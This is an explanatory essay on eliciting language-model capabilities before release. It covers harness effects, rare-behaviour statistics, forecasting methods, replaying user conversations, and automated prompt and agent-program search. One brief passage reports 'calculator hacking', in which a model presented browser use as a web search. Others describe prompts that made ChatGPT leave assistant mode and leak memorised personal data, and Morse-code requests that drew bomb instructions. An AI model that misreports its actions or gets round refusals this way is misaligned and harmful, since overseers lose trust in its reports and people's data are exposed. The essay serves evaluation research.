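Researchers disagree about whether better models depend less on their harness. *Beyond the Model* (2026) finds that the advantage of complex harnesses over a minimal one generally shrinks as models improve on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs for models to fix. But *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on a harder set of software problems with a standardised harness and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

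The effect may depend on the type of task. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) describes a study by Starace that tested five models with three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants. Changing the scaffold moved a single model's score by up to 28 points. On the harder questions, the most capable model gained the most, although Starace had predicted that better models would be less sensitive to the scaffold. In another comparison, of ten models, the more capable ones benefited more from a better harness on open-ended programming work.

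Developers have trained their models heavily to fix software bugs, which could explain why a simple harness is now nearly enough for that task. Testers looking for new or dangerous abilities work mostly on tasks that models have not been heavily trained to do, so they should not assume that a simple harness is enough.

### Building tools before they exist

If a model might soon have a browser, a longer memory or a better agent program, testers can build a rough version and see what the model does with it. The rough version can be simple. In the TaskRabbit test, the testers had no browsing tool, so a person did the browsing. If a model fails even with a patient human helper, testers also learn that it probably lacks more than the tool.

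Agent programs often take little time to build. *Reproducing ARC Evals' recent report on language model agents* describes how one person reproduced results from the study by Kinniment and colleagues with a home-made agent and two or three hours of work on the prompt. They expected the agent to fail the last three tasks and doubted that running them was worth the time or money. In Redwood Research's *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, a researcher reports reaching 50% on an earlier puzzle benchmark in the ARC-AGI series after about six days of work. His approach had GPT-4o write many candidate programs for each puzzle and then chose among their answers.

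METR has turned this approach into a procedure for testing dangerous abilities. Testers look at why an agent failed and correct the failures that a developer or user could easily fix later. METR hopes that a small, experienced team can do this within a month. It warns that the result may still be too low if some fixable weakness doesn't show up as a specific failure, or too high if testers excuse a real failure.

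A month of such work would have been reasonable during the seven months between the end of GPT-4's training and its release. The absence of AutoGPT therefore did not justify omitting agent tests, and the Center did run them.

It is harder to know which tool to build. *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that GPT-4o solved 19% of the problems in SWE-bench, the collection from which SWE-bench Verified is drawn, using the best public scaffolds "at the time". *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists GPT-4o scores ranging from 23.2% with SWE-agent, which lets the model explore the code freely, to 38.8% with Agentless. These two scores may come from a different selection of problems than the 19%, but the gap between them shows how much the choice of scaffold mattered.

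Agentless deliberately gives the model less freedom than a typical agent program. Testers who expected future scaffolds to be more elaborate would have built the wrong prototype. They could have built several different ones, which would have taken more work but would not have required them to predict which design would work best.

Prototypes don't help testers find abilities that come from later training. OpenAI wrote that the Center would have to test the final version of GPT-4 and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could reliably judge the risk. OpenAI could have made both possible before the launch by giving the Center more access and time. Even then, the results would have applied only to the March version, and OpenAI would have had to repeat the tests when it updated the model in June.

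## Discoveries that depended on the number and variety of users

Even if testers have every tool they need, a developer may still learn something new after release, because the public sends far more queries than a test team and includes people with unusual knowledge, hobbies and purposes. The developer can make up for the smaller number of queries by running more tests or by estimating what more tests would show. To cover the same variety of users, it has to find people like these or imitate them.

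### Where the figure of a million people comes from

Dario Amodei said that developers have to "deploy it to a million people" before they learn some of what a model can do. The Washington Post quoted him on February 17, 2023, in *Microsoft's AI chatbot is going off the rails* (De Vynck, Lerman and Tiku, 2023). According to The Day's reprint, *Microsoft's AI chatbot might love you or hate you*, he made the remark at a conference while discussing his time at OpenAI. Besides the JavaScript websites, he mentioned that GPT-3 had unexpectedly turned out to speak Italian. He added that a developer could make a model "very good at like cyberattacks" without knowing it.

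Amodei probably meant "a million" figuratively, since a far smaller group discovered that GPT-3 could make websites. CFG applies the remark to ChatGPT, which gained a million users within five days of its release. But its example didn't require many users either, since two researchers discovered that ChatGPT responded absurdly when asked to repeat certain strange words.

The Post article also describes a discovery that needed far fewer than a million people. Microsoft had launched a chatbot for its Bing search engine the week before, and thousands of people had used it. A handful of journalists, researchers and analysts soon found that it could turn hostile, and it told one columnist that it was in love with him. Microsoft responded with an update meant to improve long conversations, which were unusual, since 90% of conversations had fewer than 15 messages. If length was the cause, a test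 team that held only short conversations could have missed the problem, however many it held.

### How many tries a rare behaviour takes

Suppose every query has the same small chance *p* of producing a certain behaviour. The chance that none of *n* queries produces it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Chance per query | 10,000 queries | 1 million queries | 10 million queries |
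|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.01% | 1% | 9.5% |

A team that runs 10,000 queries has about a 1% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in a million queries. If the public runs 10 million queries, users will almost certainly see it, probably about ten times.

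A test that finds nothing therefore does not rule out rare behaviours. If *p* were 3 in 10,000, a test of 10,000 queries would have about a 5% chance of finding nothing. So finding nothing in a test of that size shows, with 95% confidence, only that *p* is below about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, 10 million uses would produce about 3,000 cases.

Testers can often afford to send more queries. They need about 3 million for a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million behaviour, which would cost $3,000 at a tenth of a cent per query. Recognising the behaviour is harder. If an automated grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand, testers must read about 3,000 false alarms to find about three real cases.

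Real queries also differ in how likely they are to produce a behaviour, so testers are more likely to find it by varying their queries than by repeating them. Suppose that one query in 500,000 produces the behaviour half the time and all the others never do. The average chance per query is still one in a million. Testers who send 3 million different queries have a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour, as before. Testers who send 10,000 different queries 300 times each also collect 3 million answers, but they have only about a 2% chance, because their list probably doesn't include a query that can produce the behaviour.

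If one prompt in 500,000 works half the time, anyone who learns that prompt can use it, so the model comes close to having a capability in the sense used here. If every prompt works one time in a million, the model can't do the task reliably with any prompt. Even then, a single success can do harm if it gives someone dangerous information that they can recognise as correct.

### Forecasting what a larger public will see

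Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, proposed a way to estimate, from a small test, how a model will behave across many more queries. Most of them worked at Anthropic. Their method uses the fact that queries differ, and it can produce a forecast even if no answer in the test showed the behaviour. It has five steps:

1. Choose a behaviour, and collect test queries that might produce it.
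2. Measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled answer shows the behaviour. Testers can sample many answers and count the hits. If the behaviour is writing one exact sentence, they can instead calculate its probability from the probabilities the model gives to each token.
3. Convert each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), using natural logarithms. A higher probability gives a higher score.
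4. Take the ten queries with the highest scores. For each one, work out what fraction of all the test queries scored at least as high, and fit a straight line between the scores and the logarithms of these fractions.
5. Extend the line to a smaller fraction, such as 1 in 100,000, read off the score and convert it back into a probability.

The result is an estimate of the elicitation probability of the most dangerous query among 100,000. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives a reason to expect a straight line. The largest of many random values often follows a Gumbel distribution. In its upper tail, the fraction of values above a given level falls exponentially as the level rises, so the logarithm of that fraction falls in a straight line. Two other distributions are possible, and Jones and colleagues relied mainly on experiments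 to show that this one fits.

The following invented example uses two measured points instead of ten.

| Fraction of queries | Elicitation probability at that level | Score | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.1% | −1.93 | measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | −1.53 | measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.6% | −1.12 | forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 13% | −0.72 | forecast |

The highest score rises by about 0.41 each time the number of queries grows tenfold. In a test of 1,000 queries, the best one succeeds once in 100 tries. Among 100,000 queries, the best one is forecast to succeed about once in eight tries.

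The paper's forecasting formula contains a sign error. If *S* is the fraction of queries that score above *Q*, the line is log *S* = *aQ* + *b*. Setting *S* to 1/*n* gives *Q* = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*, but the paper prints −(log *n* − *b*)/*a*. In the example, *a* is about −5.68 and *b* about −15.58, so the printed formula would give 99% for 100,000 queries instead of 13%. The error is probably a misprint, because forecasts made with the printed formula would not have matched the results as well as the paper's forecasts did.

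#### How accurate the forecasts were

For their main test, Jones and colleagues chose 19 pieces of hazardous chemical or biological information. For each one, a model wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw it out. The researchers made forecasts from small samples of these queries and compared the forecasts with results from much larger samples. They tested two Claude models and their base models.

Forecasts based on 900 queries predicted the highest elicitation probability among 90,000 queries to within a factor of ten 86% of the time. Across all the sample sizes tested, the share was 72%. The new method, which fitted a curve to the ten highest scores, had an average error of a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. The simpler method also underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates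 are the worse mistake here because they give developers false confidence.

These figures give the probability of one exact sentence. A model can express the same information in many wordings, so this probability may be tiny even when the risk is not. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted any that contained a key term. In some cases, no query in the small sample worked more than half the time but at least one in the larger sample did. The forecasts predicted 75% of these cases, so a developer relying on them would have missed the rest.

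Testers can also use the forecasts to decide how to spend a budget. Jones and colleagues compared a cheap model that writes many queries with an expensive one that writes fewer but better ones. Choosing by the forecasts was right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. When the two options differed by a factor of more than 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

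#### What has to be known in advance

The method works only for a behaviour that testers have specified beforehand, since they need to measure how often it occurs. A developer cannot use a forecast about hazardous chemistry to predict what a model can do with web pages or chess. The test queries also have to resemble the ones the public will send. If the only query that works comes from a kind of user who is missing from the test, the ten highest scores will not reflect it. Jones and colleagues did not study differences between test queries and public ones, or attackers who adjust their queries after seeing the model's answers. Their largest test sets were at most a thousand times the size of the small samples, while a popular model receives billions of queries a day.

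Several papers from 2026 improve the measurements, but their methods still require testers to define what they are looking for. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) presents a more precise way to estimate the probability of an individual rare event, which could improve the inputs to the forecasts. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) covers how to estimate the likelihood of rare outputs and how to generate examples of them to study. Both tasks use a function that measures a chosen property of the model's answer.

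*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also reports successful forecasts for unseen queries. It used 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests, and forecast the risk in 70% of these queries from the other 30%. This was easier than Jones and colleagues' task, because the larger group was only 2.3 times the size of the smaller one. The split was also random, so paraphrases of the same request could fall into both groups.

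### Replaying the conversations of earlier users

Developers that already have a public product can test a new model on some of the varied requests its users have made, so testers don't have to imagine what the public might ask. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company takes recent conversations with an older model, removes that model's last answer and has the new model write a replacement. Models also seem less able to tell that they are being tested. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests, compared with nearly all of the traditional tests.

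For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, excluding users who had not allowed their data to be used for improving models. It measured 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour, such as lying about the use of tools. The typical forecast of a behaviour's frequency was off by a factor of 1.5, although the worst errors were about ten times larger. For behaviours whose frequency changed substantially after GPT-5.4's release, the paper's method correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts.

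This method can also reveal behaviours that nobody has named. OpenAI searched the simulated answers for new kinds of misconduct and found "calculator hacking", in which a model used a browser tool as a calculator but presented the action as a web search. It was the only new kind that OpenAI identified in the real traffic from those releases. The search was retrospective, so it shows only that OpenAI could have found this behaviour before release. One case is also weak evidence of how many others the method would catch.

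OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A run of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including something that happens once in ten million. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) identifies the same weakness and proposes collecting examples of rare behaviour at increasing levels of severity.

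Old conversations also reflect what people thought the old model could do. People who learn that a chatbot plays chess badly may stop asking it to play, leaving few chess games in its logs to replay with the next model. OpenAI acknowledges that people may use a more capable model differently. In its tests, imperfect simulation caused more of the largest errors than changes in users' requests did, but the tests covered successive models in one product line. Changes in requests could have a larger effect for a new kind of product.

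Outside testers can't see a developer's private conversations, but they can use public ones. OpenAI tried this with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, and the average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. A small group can therefore test a model on a wide range of ordinary requests without recruiting many people.

### Chess on release day

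Chess seems to be a good example of an ability that only a varied public would find. OpenAI's language models were not designed to play it, and chess players would recognise the prompt that revealed the ability. Carlini (2023) explains in *Playing chess with large language models* that until then, getting a machine-learning model to play chess well meant building it for games and training it against itself.

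OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct on September 18, 2023. The same day, a programmer reported that it played chess at an Elo rating of around 1800. The model had made no illegal moves and had beaten a chess program set to a level of about 1700. A player rated 1800 is expected to score about 99% against someone rated 1000 and about 24% against someone rated 2000.

This programmer already had a test ready. He had tried to get GPT-4 to play at a rating of about 1000, using long instructions, descriptions of the board and chain-of-thought prompting, but it lost badly to a program that looked only one move ahead, and he published the failure. With the new model, he succeeded within hours of its release. The discovery didn't require a million users, because he had been waiting for a model that could pass his test.

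Two differences may explain the change. ChatGPT is designed for conversation, whereas gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct continues a text, so a user can give it the record of a game and have it write the next move. The training data may also have mattered. Willison (2024) quotes a December 2023 paper in which OpenAI said that it trained GPT-4 on chess games in PGN, the standard format for recording moves, and included only games between players rated 1800 or higher. OpenAI did not say this about gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, but similar training data could explain why it played at about that level.

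Anyone at OpenAI who knew that the company had selected these games could have foreseen the ability, and had a specific reason to test it by giving the model a game record to continue. Outsiders did not know this, but *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* had given them a clue. It reported that ChatGPT could play at a rating of around 1000 with the right prompt, even though people were sharing videos of its illegal moves.

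Later tests made the result look more unusual. The blog post *Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess by dynomight* tested 13 models against a chess program on its lowest setting and found gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct far ahead of the rest. It suggested four explanations: instruction training destroys an ability that large base models have, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was trained on more chess games, some model designs suit chess better, or different kinds of training data compete with each other.

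In further experiments, changes to the prompt improved the results of other models. Willison reports that including three examples of positions and valid moves gave "a huge boost in performance", and that having the model repeat all the previous moves before choosing the next one also helped. Some of the failures were therefore due to the prompt. But Willison noted in November 2024 that no model from another developer had yet shown any talent for chess, which fits the view that OpenAI's choice of training data was important.

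This case depended very little on the number of users. A tester needed an interest in chess, a familiar file format and a free chess program as an opponent. Many companies could find an employee with all three.

### Recognising the author of a draft

Some users discovered that a language model could identify who was writing to it. In one anecdote, the nanotechnology researcher Eric Drexler was using GPT-4's base model to help with a draft. He set up a simulated conversation about the text, and the model repeatedly identified him as its author. In another, a programmer gave the base model two paragraphs of an unpublished blog post. After about two rounds, it generated a link to the place where she kept her drafts, and the link included her name.

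These anecdotes are weak evidence of how well the ability works. Both reached the public second-hand, and nobody counted the times the model guessed wrong or named no one. The drafts may also have contained an obvious clue, such as a subject that only a few people write about.

The ability is plausible, though. Identifying a text's author helps a base model predict what comes next. If the training data includes hundreds of pages by someone, the model can connect that person's style and interests with their name. Statisticians were already using word frequencies in the 1960s to work out who had written disputed essays in *The Federalist*.

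Ordinary tests were unlikely to reveal this ability. Most evaluators gave an instruction-trained model a set task, and OpenAI had trained these models to avoid speculative answers. GPT-4's outside testers had also worked mainly with instruction-trained versions. The people who noticed the ability were using a model for open-ended continuations of their own writing, and they knew at once that the name was right.

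Having many users could not have helped much with this discovery, because OpenAI never opened GPT-4's base model to the general public. The discovery came from a small group with unusual access, some of whom had published a great deal online. Testers could have imitated them using existing techniques, by collecting unpublished drafts from 100 well-known bloggers and asking the model to continue each one with a note about its author. This would have required permission and a few days.

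In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab and colleagues (2023) systematically tested a related ability in October 2023, seven months after GPT-4's release. They gave nine language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for personal details such as location, age, occupation and income. The models' guesses were checked against details that people had worked out from the profiles, using extra information and web searches. GPT-4's first guess was right about 85% of the time, and its top three guesses included the right answer about 95% of the time.

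Many of the clues were indirect. One commenter complained about waiting for a "hook turn", a manoeuvre at intersections that is typical of Melbourne. A model can guess the city from general knowledge of Melbourne, without having seen the user's other writing, so the study does not confirm that GPT-4 can name the author of a draft. It does show that a small team can collect texts, ask a model direct questions, and measure how well it infers facts about a writer.

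OpenAI could have run the same test before GPT-4's launch to see whether the model could infer personal details from ordinary comments. It had good reason to, because it had looked for invasions of privacy and knew that people had long identified authors by their writing.

### What ChatGPT's users missed

A large public may not reliably find what testers miss. ChatGPT already had about 100 million weekly users in November 2023, when *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) showed that it could reproduce long passages of its training data word for word.

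Researchers found an unusual kind of prompt that made ChatGPT stop behaving like an assistant and continue text more like a base model. Some of its output was copied from the web, including people's contact details. They spent about $200 on queries and recovered more than 10,000 different passages. They told OpenAI about the problem and waited 90 days before publishing.

The elicitation probability of these prompts was high enough that the researchers didn't need an enormous number of tries. But ordinary users had little reason to send such prompts, which don't help with homework, emails or code. Another million such users would have added many queries but very few prompts like these. A forecast based on ordinary conversations would have failed for the same reason.

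Users would also have had trouble recognising the result, because someone who sees a strange paragraph can't easily tell whether the model invented it or copied it. By contrast, anyone can see whether a web page works, and a chess player can check a move. Nasr and colleagues checked for copying by comparing ChatGPT's output with several terabytes of text from the web, which few users could have done.

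The researchers, by contrast, knew what to look for. In 2020, a group that included Carlini and some OpenAI employees had extracted training data from GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, so OpenAI had good reason to test ChatGPT for the same problem. But the older method would have given a reassuring result, because it recovered much less training data from ChatGPT than from base models. To find the problem, testers had to suspect that instruction training had only hidden the memorised text, and look for a way around that training.

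OpenAI could probably have found this before release by giving a few specialists time and access. The specialists would have needed to use the model in a way most people did not, like the AI Dungeon players who got a model to reason in steps. The specialists would also have needed a way to check the results, which a large number of users could not have found by chance.

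## The argument that elicitation strategies cannot be searched exhaustively

Some researchers draw a general lesson from cases like the prompts that made ChatGPT repeat its training data. Whatever testers try before release, someone may later succeed with something else. The argument has three premises:

1. There are far too many elicitation strategies for anyone to try them all.
2. A model's failure under one strategy is weak evidence about how it would do under another.
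3. People go on inventing new kinds of strategy after a model's release.

If all three are true, a failed search never proves that a model lacks an ability.

### Who makes the argument

On July 17, 2020, five weeks after OpenAI opened the interface to GPT-3, Gwern (2020) told the model's users that "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence," where sampling means having the model generate text. He based this on his own experiments. In the overwhelming majority of cases where GPT-3 had seemed to fail, he eventually found a prompt and settings that worked. This is one enthusiast's impression of tasks he chose himself, so it doesn't show how often a failure on a randomly chosen task would be the tester's fault.

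In *NN Inner Monologue*, Gwern later applied the maxim to step-by-step prompting, which he notes nobody had predicted. Reynolds and McDonell similarly warned in 2021 that the prevailing methods of formal testing might not sufficiently probe the new abilities of language models.

By 2025, a more cautious version had wide support. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) set out research priorities in *Singapore Consensus* after a conference of more than 100 participants, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They write that current tests generally cannot yet rule out a given harmful ability. In their example, people discovered only after a model's release that it consistently gave bomb-building instructions when asked in Morse code. Their claim is weaker than Gwern's maxim, which would apply however good the tests became. Song and colleagues evidently think that testing can improve,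 since they call for better elicitation and for efficient ways to infer that a model has a rare or suppressed ability.

### How much the number of prompts matters

GPT-3 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are 50,257¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁷, possible prompts of ten tokens. Testing them all at a billion per second would take about 3 × 10³⁰ years. Most useful prompts are longer than ten tokens, and scaffolds add further variations, so testers cannot try every elicitation strategy.

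A search doesn't need to try every strategy to succeed, though. If one prompt in 20 works, a tester who picks 59 at random has about a 95% chance of including at least one that works, whether the collection contains a thousand prompts or 10⁴⁷. If only one in 10²⁰ works, random search would almost certainly fail. The difficulty depends on how common working prompts are among those that testers would actually try.

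On some tasks, good prompts are common even among random strings. In *Strings from the Library of Babel*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2023) had models classify short texts, for example by deciding whether a film review was positive. A typical prompt puts the word "Answer:" between the review and the label. They replaced that word with random tokens. Across nine datasets and eight models, a random string had on average a better than 40% chance of beating the wordings people had chosen.

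They then drew 160 random strings, tried each on 64 practice examples and kept the best. With a version of GPT-2 from 2019, this raised average accuracy from 50.5% to 62.3%. So a random search of a huge space found a useful string within 160 tries. But these tasks only require a choice among a few labels, and a random string may help by correcting a model's tendency to favour one of them. Random strings are less likely to help with arithmetic, where the model isn't choosing among a few labels.

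### Kojima's 16 wordings

Kojima and colleagues provide the best evidence on how common good prompts for reasoning are. They compared "Let's think step by step" with 15 other phrases on MultiArith word problems, using OpenAI's text-davinci-002. Without a phrase, the model solved 17.7% of the problems.

| Phrase placed before the model's answer | Type | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Let's think step by step. | encourages reasoning | 78.7% |
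| First, | encourages reasoning | 77.3% |
| Let's think about this logically. | encourages reasoning | 74.5% |
| Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps. | encourages reasoning | 72.2% |
| Let's be realistic and think step by step. | encourages reasoning | 70.8% |
| Let's think like a detective step by step. | encourages reasoning | 70.3% |
| Let's think | encourages reasoning | 57.5% |
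| Before we dive into the answer, | encourages reasoning | 55.7% |
| The answer is after the proof. | encourages reasoning | 45.7% |
| Don't think. Just feel. | misleading | 18.8% |
| Let's think step by step but reach an incorrect answer. | misleading | 18.7% |
| Let's count the number of "a" in the question. | misleading | 16.7% |
| By using the fact that the earth is round, | misleading | 9.3% |
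| By the way, I found a good restaurant nearby. | irrelevant | 17.5% |
| Abrakadabra! | irrelevant | 15.5% |
| It's a beautiful day. | irrelevant | 13.1% |

Each of the nine phrases that encouraged reasoning more than doubled the score. A tester who picked one of them at random could have expected a score of about 67%. None of the seven misleading or irrelevant phrases raised the score by more than about one point.

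Testers could therefore have discovered the ability without finding the exact sentence "Let's think step by step." Reynolds and McDonell's earlier phrase about splitting the problem into steps, whose effect they had not measured, scored within seven points of the best prompt. The single word "First," from a paper on controlling robots, came even closer.

These results count against the premise that failure under one strategy reveals little about others. If "Let's think" had not helped at all, a tester would have had good reason to doubt that "Let's think about this logically" would, whereas a failure with "Abrakadabra!" would not have been evidence about either. Strategies fall into groups that work for the same reason, so testers can learn about a whole group by trying a few of its members.

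But the table doesn't show how easy it is to find the right family of phrases. Kojima and colleagues already knew that reasoning might help, and they chose the nine phrases that worked for that reason. A tester without that idea could easily have written 16 phrases like those in the bottom half of the table.

The exact wording of a prompt also affects how large an ability looks. In *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested phrases on the harder problems of GSM8K with PaLM 2-L, a Google base model. The model scored 34.0% with no phrase, 71.8% with "Let's think step by step." and 60.5% with "Let's solve the problem together." With a sentence that combined the two, "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step.", it scored 49.4%. A tester who tried only the combined sentence would have noticed the ability but badly underestimated it.

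### Having a model search for the wording

Trying many wordings by hand is slow, and researchers have automated the work. Most of their methods follow the same steps:

1. **Propose.** A language model writes some candidate prompts, usually after seeing a few solved examples of the task.
2. **Score.** A program runs each candidate on practice problems with known answers and counts the correct results.
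3. **Keep.** The program discards all but the best candidates.
4. **Vary.** The language model writes new candidates that resemble the best ones or try to improve on them, and the program scores these too.
5. **Check.** The researchers test the winner on problems that the search did not use, because a prompt can do well on the practice problems by luck.

Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022) introduced a method of this kind, Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*. They gave an instruction-trained version of GPT-3 five inputs with the correct outputs and had it guess the instruction behind them. Fifty guesses were usually enough. The best guess equalled or beat an instruction written by a person on all 24 simple language tasks, such as forming plurals, and on 17 of 21 harder tasks. Generating variations of the best guesses added little,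 and the quality of the guesses stopped improving after about three rounds.

APE also improved on Kojima's phrase, but its search relied on that phrase, which people had already found. Zhou and colleagues first used "Let's think step by step" to generate reasoning, and kept only the reasoning that led to correct answers. They then searched for a phrase beginning with "Let's" that made this reasoning as probable as possible. The result was a longer instruction to work step by step "to be sure we have the right answer". It raised the MultiArith score from 78.7% to 82.0%, and the GSM8K score from 40.7% to 43.0%. The new phrase did not help every model. On GSM8K, Yang and colleagues found that it scored about one point higher than the original with Google's text-bison, but 13 points lower with PaLM 2-L.

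At each step of Yang and colleagues' own method, Optimization by PROmpting (OPRO), the proposing model receives the 20 best instructions so far with their scores, along with three sample problems, and writes eight new instructions. The program scores each one on about 260 practice problems from GSM8K. One search began with "Let's solve the problem", which scored 60.5%. The search had produced "Let's break it down!" (71.3%) by the fourth step and "Let's do the math!" (78.2%) by the sixth. The best instruction, "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step.", appeared at step 107 and scored 80.2%.

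Most of the gain therefore came within the first 48 new instructions. Scoring them took about 12,500 answers, which would cost $12.50 at a tenth of a cent each.

Another of their searches is more relevant to pre-release testing, because nobody supplied a phrase about solving or thinking. PaLM 2-L, still a base model, proposed instructions for itself, starting from an empty instruction (32.2%) and "The answer is" (33.3%). It produced "Here you go:" (61.3%) at step 11 and "Let's do it:" (75.1%) at step 13. Neither phrase mentions reasoning, but they may have worked because, unlike "The answer is", they don't push the model to write a number immediately. The search found a large gain that wasn't apparent from the starting scores. However, PaLM 2-L dates from 2023, and its training data may have included far more worked solutions and discussion of step-by-step prompts than GPT-3's did.

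Longer prompts have even more possible variations, but a short search can improve them. Hsieh, Si and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Engineering of Long Prompts*, started with human-written prompts of 435 to 745 words for eight difficult tasks, all with worked reasoning. Their program picked one sentence at a time, had a model rephrase it and kept a small pool of the best versions. After 50 evaluations, accuracy had risen by 9.2 points on average. That figure includes the problems used in the search, so it overstates the improvement on new ones. The search also started with good prompts and had to preserve their meaning, so it could not have added worked reasoning to a prompt that had none.

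### Searching for tasks and agent programs

A search for the best prompt needs a task to start with, but testers had missed GPT-3's ability to write web pages because they never gave it that task. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) had one language model act as a scientist and propose open-ended tasks to probe another model, or a copy of itself. Models also scored the results. The method found thousands of abilities, along with surprising failures, in GPT, Claude and Llama models.

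Human evaluators largely agreed with the automatic scores. An earlier version, *Beyond Benchmarking*, reports an F1 score of 0.9 for GPT-4o, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. A developer could run this kind of search before release without waiting for the public to think of tasks. A model that proposes thousands of programming tasks would very probably include building a web page among them.

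The method probably misses some capabilities because it can only test tasks that the scientist model generates, and it needs a scorer that can recognise success. A language model alone, for example, could not have determined whether ChatGPT had copied its strange paragraphs from the web. When a model fails a task, testers don't know whether another strategy would have worked.

Other researchers have automated the design of the agent program. *Automatic Harness Evolution for Hardware Design Verification* (2026) traces how these searches grew in scope. DSPy treats an application built on a language model as a program to optimise, and GEPA improves its prompts by having a model reflect on records of earlier runs. In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, an agent writes new agent programs after studying an archive of old ones. Meta-Harness goes further by giving the model that proposes new harnesses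 the code, scores and detailed records of previous ones.

*Grow the Harness, Not the Context* (2026) starts its search with a scaffold that gives the model access to its tools but contains no complete human-designed strategy. The search changes only the scaffold's code, not the model or tools. It learns from one set of tasks, uses a second to accept or reject changes, and reserves a third for the final score.

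Testing a scaffold takes much more work than testing a sentence, because the agent has to carry out whole tasks. *HarnessFlow* (2026) therefore arranges the search as a tree. Each node is a complete harness, each branch is a change to its code, and a selection rule determines which branch gets the next trial. The paper describes the space of possible harnesses as open-ended.

*ReCreate* (2026) compares how five of the best open-source programming agents performed on the same 300 software problems. All five used GPT-4o, but with different scaffolds. Only 52 of the problems were solved by all five. The best agent missed 37 problems that at least one of the others solved, and each of the rest missed between 65 and 82. Some of this difference is probably chance, since a single agent may solve different problems when it runs twice. Still, the results support the premise that failure under one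 strategy is weak evidence about others, at least when the strategies differ as much as these agents do.

The gap in scores between scaffolds is smaller for stronger models, at least on software problems. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* reports that, on similar problems, scores varied with the scaffold from 33.6% to 53.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only from 73.2% to 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5.

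### Whether such a search was possible in 2020

An automated search needs problems with known answers, a way to propose candidate strategies, and a model that does noticeably better with a good strategy than a bad one. OpenAI had such problems, since MultiArith dates from 2015 and the GPT-3 paper used thousands of arithmetic problems of its own.

The candidate phrases would have been harder to get, because the obvious source was GPT-3 itself, which had no instruction training. Zhou and colleagues tested the original GPT-3 models in this role. Larger and instruction-trained models wrote better candidates, but even small models wrote some good ones if they made enough attempts. These results were for simple tasks, and *Revisiting OPRO* (2024) argues that small models are limited as optimisers. OpenAI's staff could also have written the candidates themselves. A dozen people writing ten phrases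 each would have produced more than twice as many as the OPRO search had tried by its sixth step.

Kojima and colleagues ran the original GPT-3 on MultiArith in the spring of 2022, and their results show that it would also have shown a clear improvement. This resolves part of the uncertainty left by the scores of later models.

| Prompt | Original GPT-3, largest version |
|---|---|
| No examples, direct answer | 3.3% |
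| Eight examples, answers only | 8.1% |
| No examples, "Let's think step by step" | 19.0% |
| Eight examples with reasoning | 44.3% |

On 100 problems, the phrase would have raised the expected number of correct answers from about 3 to 19, an increase a tester could hardly have overlooked. The three smaller versions never got above 2.3% with the phrase, so the tester would have had to use the largest one.

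The scoring rule could also have hidden the improvement. If OpenAI had still required the answer to follow the question immediately, a search could have tried any number of phrases without finding that reasoning helps, because any reasoning before the answer would have been marked wrong. Someone first had to decide to let the model write freely and extract its answer afterwards.

OpenAI would also have had to assemble the search method. Researchers had published ways to score prompts automatically in 2019 and to paraphrase them in 2020, but APE, which used one language model for both, only appeared in November 2022. A search was therefore feasible in 2020, and would probably have worked if the scoring rule had allowed for reasoning. It is less clear that a competent tester would have thought to set it up that way.

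### Known and unknown kinds of strategy

Testers can find an ability without trying every possible prompt. Within a known family of strategies, effective ones are often common enough that a few dozen tries reveal the ability, and a few thousand dollars would pay for a search much larger than Yang and colleagues' first six steps. A developer can also train the model directly on the task instead of searching for the right wording.

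Inventions made after release are a more serious obstacle, because a search covers only the kinds of strategy that its designers allow. A program that varies the wording of a prompt will never test running the model in a loop with a web browser. In 2020, testers could have searched for the instruction that most improved GPT-3's arithmetic, but they had no comparable way to search through the agent programs of 2023.

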